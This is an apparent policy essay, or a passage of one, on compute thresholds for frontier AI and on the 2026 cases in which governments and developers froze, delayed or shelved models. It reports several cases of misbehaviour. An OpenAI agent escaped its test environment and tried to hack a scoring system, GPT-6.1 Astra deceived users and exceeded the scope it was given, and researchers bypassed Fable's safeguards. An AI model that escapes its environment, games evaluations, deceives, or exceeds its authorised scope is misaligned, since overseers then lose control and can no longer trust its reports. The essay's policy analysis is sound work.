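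In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss as another measure. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and developers would agree not to pass certain values until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but sees drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a developer could make its model much more capable without changing the loss.

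### A frontier model below the threshold

Kaplan also discloses in the essay that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. This matters for every compute threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for the company's strongest models to have used more.

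Suppose Heron, a hypothetical frontier model, is trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and outperforms every earlier system, and its developer earns several billion dollars a year.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Does Heron cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Yes, five times over |
| California's SB 53, frontier model | 10^26 operations | No, it used half as many |
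| California's and New York's revenue tests | $500 million a year | Its developer does |
| Google's FARO, first definition | 10^26 operations | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | Benchmark scores | Yes, if the benchmarks are current |
| MacAskill's draft treaty | 10^27 operations | No |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft ban | 10^24 operations | Yes, so nobody could train it |

Heron would be the most capable model in the world, but it would not count as a frontier model in California because it would fall below the threshold in SB 53. The law applies to developers that have trained at least one model above that threshold. If Heron's developer had trained one, it would keep its general duties under the law, but the duties attached to each new frontier model would not cover Heron. If it had not, the law would not apply to it, even with billions in revenue. The EU's threshold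 is more flexible because the Commission can also place models below it in the systemic-risk category.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The lower threshold would cover Heron, but perhaps not an equally capable system built two years later. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, developers could reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute after about 15 months, so the threshold would soon have to be lowered again.

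Developers usually keep their training compute secret, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. A regulator relying on those estimates might have put several models on the wrong side of the threshold. It would need the developer's own records and a way to check them.

### Who should make the finding

A developer knows its system best, but its incentives depend on the consequences of declaring that system AGI. Under the old contract, OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI early. If a law attached heavy duties to AGI, it would gain by denying that it had reached that level. Developers also control much of the evidence. Five figures on OpenAI's launch page for Astra changed after publication, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The published rate at which the model invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and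 back to 4.2%. These changes may have been honest corrections, but an outside examiner would have kept a record of them.

A panel set up by contract is less influenced by any one company's interests, but the companies that create it can also remove it. Microsoft and OpenAI removed theirs as soon as they had negotiated a deal they preferred, and the public had no say in the decision.

Academics can design good tests and usually have no revenue at stake, but they do have reputations at stake, and sometimes bets. Gary Marcus accused Huang of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", fairly, since Huang had offered no definition. But Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises him for turning to a list of ten requirements from a bet, some of which look more like superintelligence. Experts disagree about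 what to measure, so whoever picked the academics would also largely determine the answer.

A regulator can demand evidence and is accountable to the courts, but its officials have incentives too. They may set the threshold too low if they fear blame for a disaster, or too high if they want their country's companies to win. But a regulator is the only one of the four whose finding could bind a developer that disagreed with it. The most sensible division of work would be for independent scientists to write and revise the tests, the developer to supply its records and access to the model, and the regulator to decide whether the system has reached AGI level, subject to appeal. Aguilera Briones adds that countries that import AI need the means to challenge and revise a definition written elsewhere, or they will have to accept the one its builders use.

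### The case for doing without an AGI line

Many of the dangers do not depend on AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before it, including one that can design a pandemic virus and one that can attack power grids and banks. A regulator that waited for an AGI score of 100% could miss both.

While people argued about whether Astra was AGI, OpenAI found that it met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The finding led OpenAI to restrict the most powerful of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers, whereas the AGI claim had no practical consequences. However, OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether Astra met it.

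Testers can also measure specific capabilities more directly. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum describes an experiment in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps. For self-improvement, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that a forum of about 80 officials and experts reached a similar view. It suggests thresholds such as the ability to automate research or to work alone for long periods, rather than academic benchmarks.

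Capability triggers cover only the dangers somebody has thought to test for. A system that could do nearly everything a person can might cause harm in a way nobody anticipated, or put many people out of work without any single capability being responsible. The tests are also expensive, and running all of them on every model would waste the time of scarce evaluators. Compute and general benchmarks are still useful for choosing which models to examine closely, as long as low compute or a low score does not exempt a model that shows a dangerous ability.

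Some proposals need a general threshold. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence before anyone builds it, so inspectors would have to recognise a system approaching it, whatever particular harm that system might do. A profile of ten abilities, published for every new model, would be more useful to them than a declaration from any company's president.

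## Who has stopped or delayed a model, and on what authority?

A test result protects people only if someone with the power to stop a model acts on it. In 2026, developers and the US government froze, delayed or restricted several frontier models, and Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause. The table lists these cases and the 2023 dispute in which OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive.

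| Case | Who decided, and under what power | Evidence | How long it lasted | What changed | University scientists' say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 2023 | The board, under the company's own rules | The directors' view that he had not been candid with them | Five days | Altman returned and most of the directors left | One director worked at Georgetown University |
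| Anthropic drops its pause commitments, February 2026 | Anthropic, which can rewrite its own policy | A judgement about what rivals would do | Still in effect | Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone | None known |
| US government freezes Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The Commerce Department, under export-control law | A report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic | 18 days | A new safeguard, and earlier access for officials | None known |
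| OpenAI restricts GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | The model's hacking ability | 13 days | More government testing before the public release | Berkeley researchers created one of the benchmarks |
| OpenAI pauses a long-running agent model, reported July 2026 | OpenAI, on its own authority | The model's behaviour in internal use | Unclear; limited access was back by July 22 | New tests and closer monitoring | None known |
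| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI, under its own framework | Tests that could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | 27 days | Tighter security and stronger safeguards | None known |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, under its own standards | Worse results than its predecessor on two tests | Permanent | A later model came out in November | None known |
| White House says incident reporting is "not optional", October 2026 | President Trump's AI task force; its legal power is unclear | Incidents that Anthropic had disclosed | Still in effect | A claimed duty to report incidents and repair harm; no model stopped | None known |

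### The order that froze Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

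Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

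Anthropic tried the same exploit on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce it. If that is right, the freeze kept almost no dangerous ability from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and officials may have had reasons they left out of the letter. But according to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

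The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops innocent coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised officials computing power, staff to help with testing, and earlier access to its most advanced models. President Trump's June 2 executive order had set up voluntary early access, so the freeze probably helped the government get more of what it could previously only request.

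The legal basis for the freeze was weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" notice, which lets it tell a company in confidence that a particular export now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule the department cited covers military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including Russia and China. The order, however, covered foreigners of every nationality.

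It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but a customer who sends Fable a question never sees its code or weights. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The essay counters that the same rules exempt finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. A company challenged the order in court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to settle the question.

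Export law was also a poor tool for the purpose. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that could verify nationality would have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

### A request instead of an order

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials were worried because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

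The restricted launch began on June 26. CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and the Commerce Department then approved a wide release (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). OpenAI scheduled that release for July 9 (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). It is unclear whether the extra testing changed the model.

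Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. But the government had frozen Anthropic's best models two weeks earlier, and Axios reports that OpenAI agreed hoping to avoid the same treatment. That was probably not its only reason, since OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials before the order to Anthropic.

Accounts also differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company shared their participation with the government, whereas Stan reports that the government individually approved about 20 names. If Stan is right, officials decided which businesses could use a new product, which is a lot of power to exercise through an informal request. OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems.

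Based on its own tests, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 below the "Critical" threshold in its framework. The model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but it did not produce a complete working attack without help. OpenAI also used ExploitGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created with OpenAI and other developers. ExploitGym is the clearest university contribution to any of the 2026 cases, but the researchers had no say in the release.

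### What OpenAI stopped by itself

OpenAI made its other decisions without any known government order or request. One concerned the unreleased agent model that broke out of its test environment to post a result on GitHub. Kahn reports that, on another task, the model found that other models had submitted successful but private solutions and looked for a way to hack into the scoring system to see them.

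These failures appeared while OpenAI was using the model internally under close watch. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company halted access, turned what it had seen into new tests, and then allowed limited internal use again. An outside reviewer with only OpenAI's earlier tests would probably have missed the problem, as OpenAI did, because the model's persistence on long tasks gave it more chances to take unauthorised actions.

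The Hugging Face break-in led to a broader halt. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra paused longer, and restarted one of them on August 28.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its framework then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This rule is strict because uncertainty alone was enough to trigger it. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

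OpenAI released Astra on September 3, starting with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. The framework had therefore allowed time for stronger safeguards, but OpenAI alone decided that they were good enough.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and gave up on releasing it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope a user had authorised and the other of whether it properly reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

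The decision was a real setback for OpenAI, which had planned to release the model in October. But the company already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its upgrade came only several weeks late and it always had a leading product. A company with nothing else to sell would find it much harder to shelve a model.

OpenAI has also held back products over other kinds of harm. In March 2026 it indefinitely halted a sexually explicit version of ChatGPT after employees and investors worried about children and emotional dependence, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*. In July 2025 it delayed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests. Altman explained that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", AiNews reports.

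Companies also delay models for commercial reasons. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and had not released it by late July, reportedly because it scored too low on some coding benchmarks. From outside, a delay like this can look the same as one made for safety.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. The revised policy dropped this commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result "could result in a world that is less safe", as Axios quotes it. The argument has three steps:

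1. A pause by one company does not make its rivals pause.
2. The rivals, who may be less careful, then take the lead.
3. The most powerful models therefore end up with weaker safeguards than if the careful company had continued.

In August, OpenAI paused some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its measures, but the episode shows that one leading company's caution does not automatically make another cautious.

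The second step depends on how long the pause lasts. OpenAI slowed Astra for about four weeks and still released one of the world's leading models. A company can probably pause briefly to fix a known problem and stay competitive. The old Anthropic policy, however, could have required a pause with no clear end. Anthropic could have kept a promise to make short pauses and dropped only the promise to make open-ended ones.

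The company later acted more cautiously than the change might suggest. It limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners and, in the month before the June launch, doubled the number of staff working on Fable's safeguards. These steps reduce the danger from customers who misuse a model, but do less about the danger a model poses inside the company, which a pause in training was meant to address.

### When OpenAI's board used its power

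OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had clear legal authority, and their duty was to the company's mission, not its investors. Even so, Altman was reinstated within five days. Staff had threatened to leave, and their threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them, so they could have continued much of the same work there.

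A review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, although the episode is often described as a fight over safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how a board would fare if it stopped a dangerous model. Directors who could show the staff an alarming test result might win more support than directors who gave almost no explanation.

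Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She was a policy researcher, not a laboratory scientist, but this is the only case in the table in which someone at a university is known to have voted. She later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, which would have left directors little chance to use their votes to delay it.

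### Speed, knowledge and secrecy

Companies and the government both stopped models quickly. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's launch, and Anthropic complied the same day. Restarting the model took much longer because Anthropic and the officials had no agreed standard for when it was safe enough. Even so, the two government interventions lasted 18 and 13 days, while OpenAI voluntarily slowed Astra for 27. Government review doesn't have to take longer than a voluntary delay, although officials had a head start on GPT-5.6 because they had previewed it before the restricted launch.

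The companies knew far more about their models than the government did. OpenAI discovered its agent's behaviour by watching it work, while officials learned of Fable's weakness from a report by another company's researchers. They then relied on the developers' experts to help assess the models. CAISI, whose director resigned in July after about three months, could test safeguards well enough to judge them, but it was poorly placed to lead.

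A lack of computing power does not seem to have kept universities out of pre-release testing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in Nvidia's older A100 chips, on automated attempts to defeat GPT-5.6's safeguards. At roughly three A100s to one H100, the Texas supercomputer Horizon could do that work in about 23 hours if the whole machine were used. University scientists could occasionally run a test of that size if they had access to the model before its release.

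The public could read the Commerce Department's letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. But the company itself disclosed the agent's failures and the Astra slowdown, in some detail. OpenAI's safety committee, which a Carnegie Mellon professor chaired in late 2025, may have had a say in all these decisions, but its proceedings are confidential.

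Commercial pressure affected the decisions but did not always favour release. Anthropic said it dropped its promise because it feared rivals, and in 2023 investors pressed for Altman's return. But investors also helped to stop the explicit chatbot. In August both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares, which gave them reason both to release impressive products and to avoid a scandal.

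### Three ways to read these cases

Supporters of self-regulation can point to OpenAI, which paused one model, slowed another and abandoned a third without being ordered to. This is better evidence than any published promise, because OpenAI lost time or money with each decision. But almost all of it comes from one company in one summer, just after the government had shown it was willing to intervene. OpenAI also knew that a bad incident could lead to an order like the one Anthropic received. It is impossible to say how much restraint it would have shown without that threat.

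Others conclude that only governments can compel developers. The export-control order is the only case in which someone took a model off the market against its developer's wishes, and no company framework could have done that. But the order applied only to Anthropic, which reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Both stayed available. The October notice on incidents supports this conclusion less strongly, because its legal force is uncertain and it came only weeks after the president approved a voluntary system, a contrast that VandeHei and Allen call striking.

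A third reading is that improvised state power combines the faults of both systems. The government used the full force of the law without a published standard, written evidence or a set way for the company to get its model back. Axios reports that officials privately admitted a hands-off approach was untenable, and describes both interventions as "improvised regulation". Anthropic made a similar complaint in June, when it backed a government power to block unsafe models but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

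This third reading fits the evidence best, with one qualification. The freeze was clearly worse than the same power would have been under a good statute, but not necessarily worse than having no power at all, because the same order would have been valuable if Amazon's researchers had found a truly dangerous weakness. Officials also seem to have learned from the freeze. They handled GPT-5.6 before its launch, with a request and a round of tests, and no customer lost a tool they already relied on.

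### The cases missing from the record

These cases cannot show how often companies put safety first, because the public mostly sees the decisions to stop or delay a release. Suppose the leading developers made 40 release decisions in a year and delayed four models for safety. If nobody had serious concerns about the other 36, the companies acted on every warning. If staff had raised serious concerns about 12 of the 36 and the companies released those models anyway, they acted on four of 16 warnings. An outsider would see the same four delays in either case.

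The known cases may also understate how often companies hold models back, since a company gets no credit for quietly dropping a dangerous model early in training or postponing a release it never announced. OpenAI appears in most of these cases partly because it announced its decisions or someone leaked them. Google, Meta and xAI may appear less often because their models were safer, they took more risks, or they kept their decisions better hidden.

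A few records would settle most of this:

- **Planned dates.** A developer would register its intended release date before the final tests, so that others could see every delay.
- **Warnings.** It would log each serious objection from staff or outside testers and what managers did about it.
- **Reasons.** It would record whether it delayed a model for safety, performance or cost, with the test results that supported the decision.
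- **Government files.** Officials would keep the evidence behind each order or request, the tests they ran, and their reasons for lifting it.
- **Committee votes.** Boards and safety committees would record who voted, including any academics, and what information they had.

Much of this could stay confidential for a year or two, as long as independent researchers could eventually study all of it. Companies might record fewer warnings if they expected outsiders to read the log, so the rules would also have to protect staff who kept their own copies or reported directly to a regulator. In Europe, the AI Office could use its existing powers to ask for some of these records. In the United States, Congress would have to require them or the developers would have to agree to provide them.
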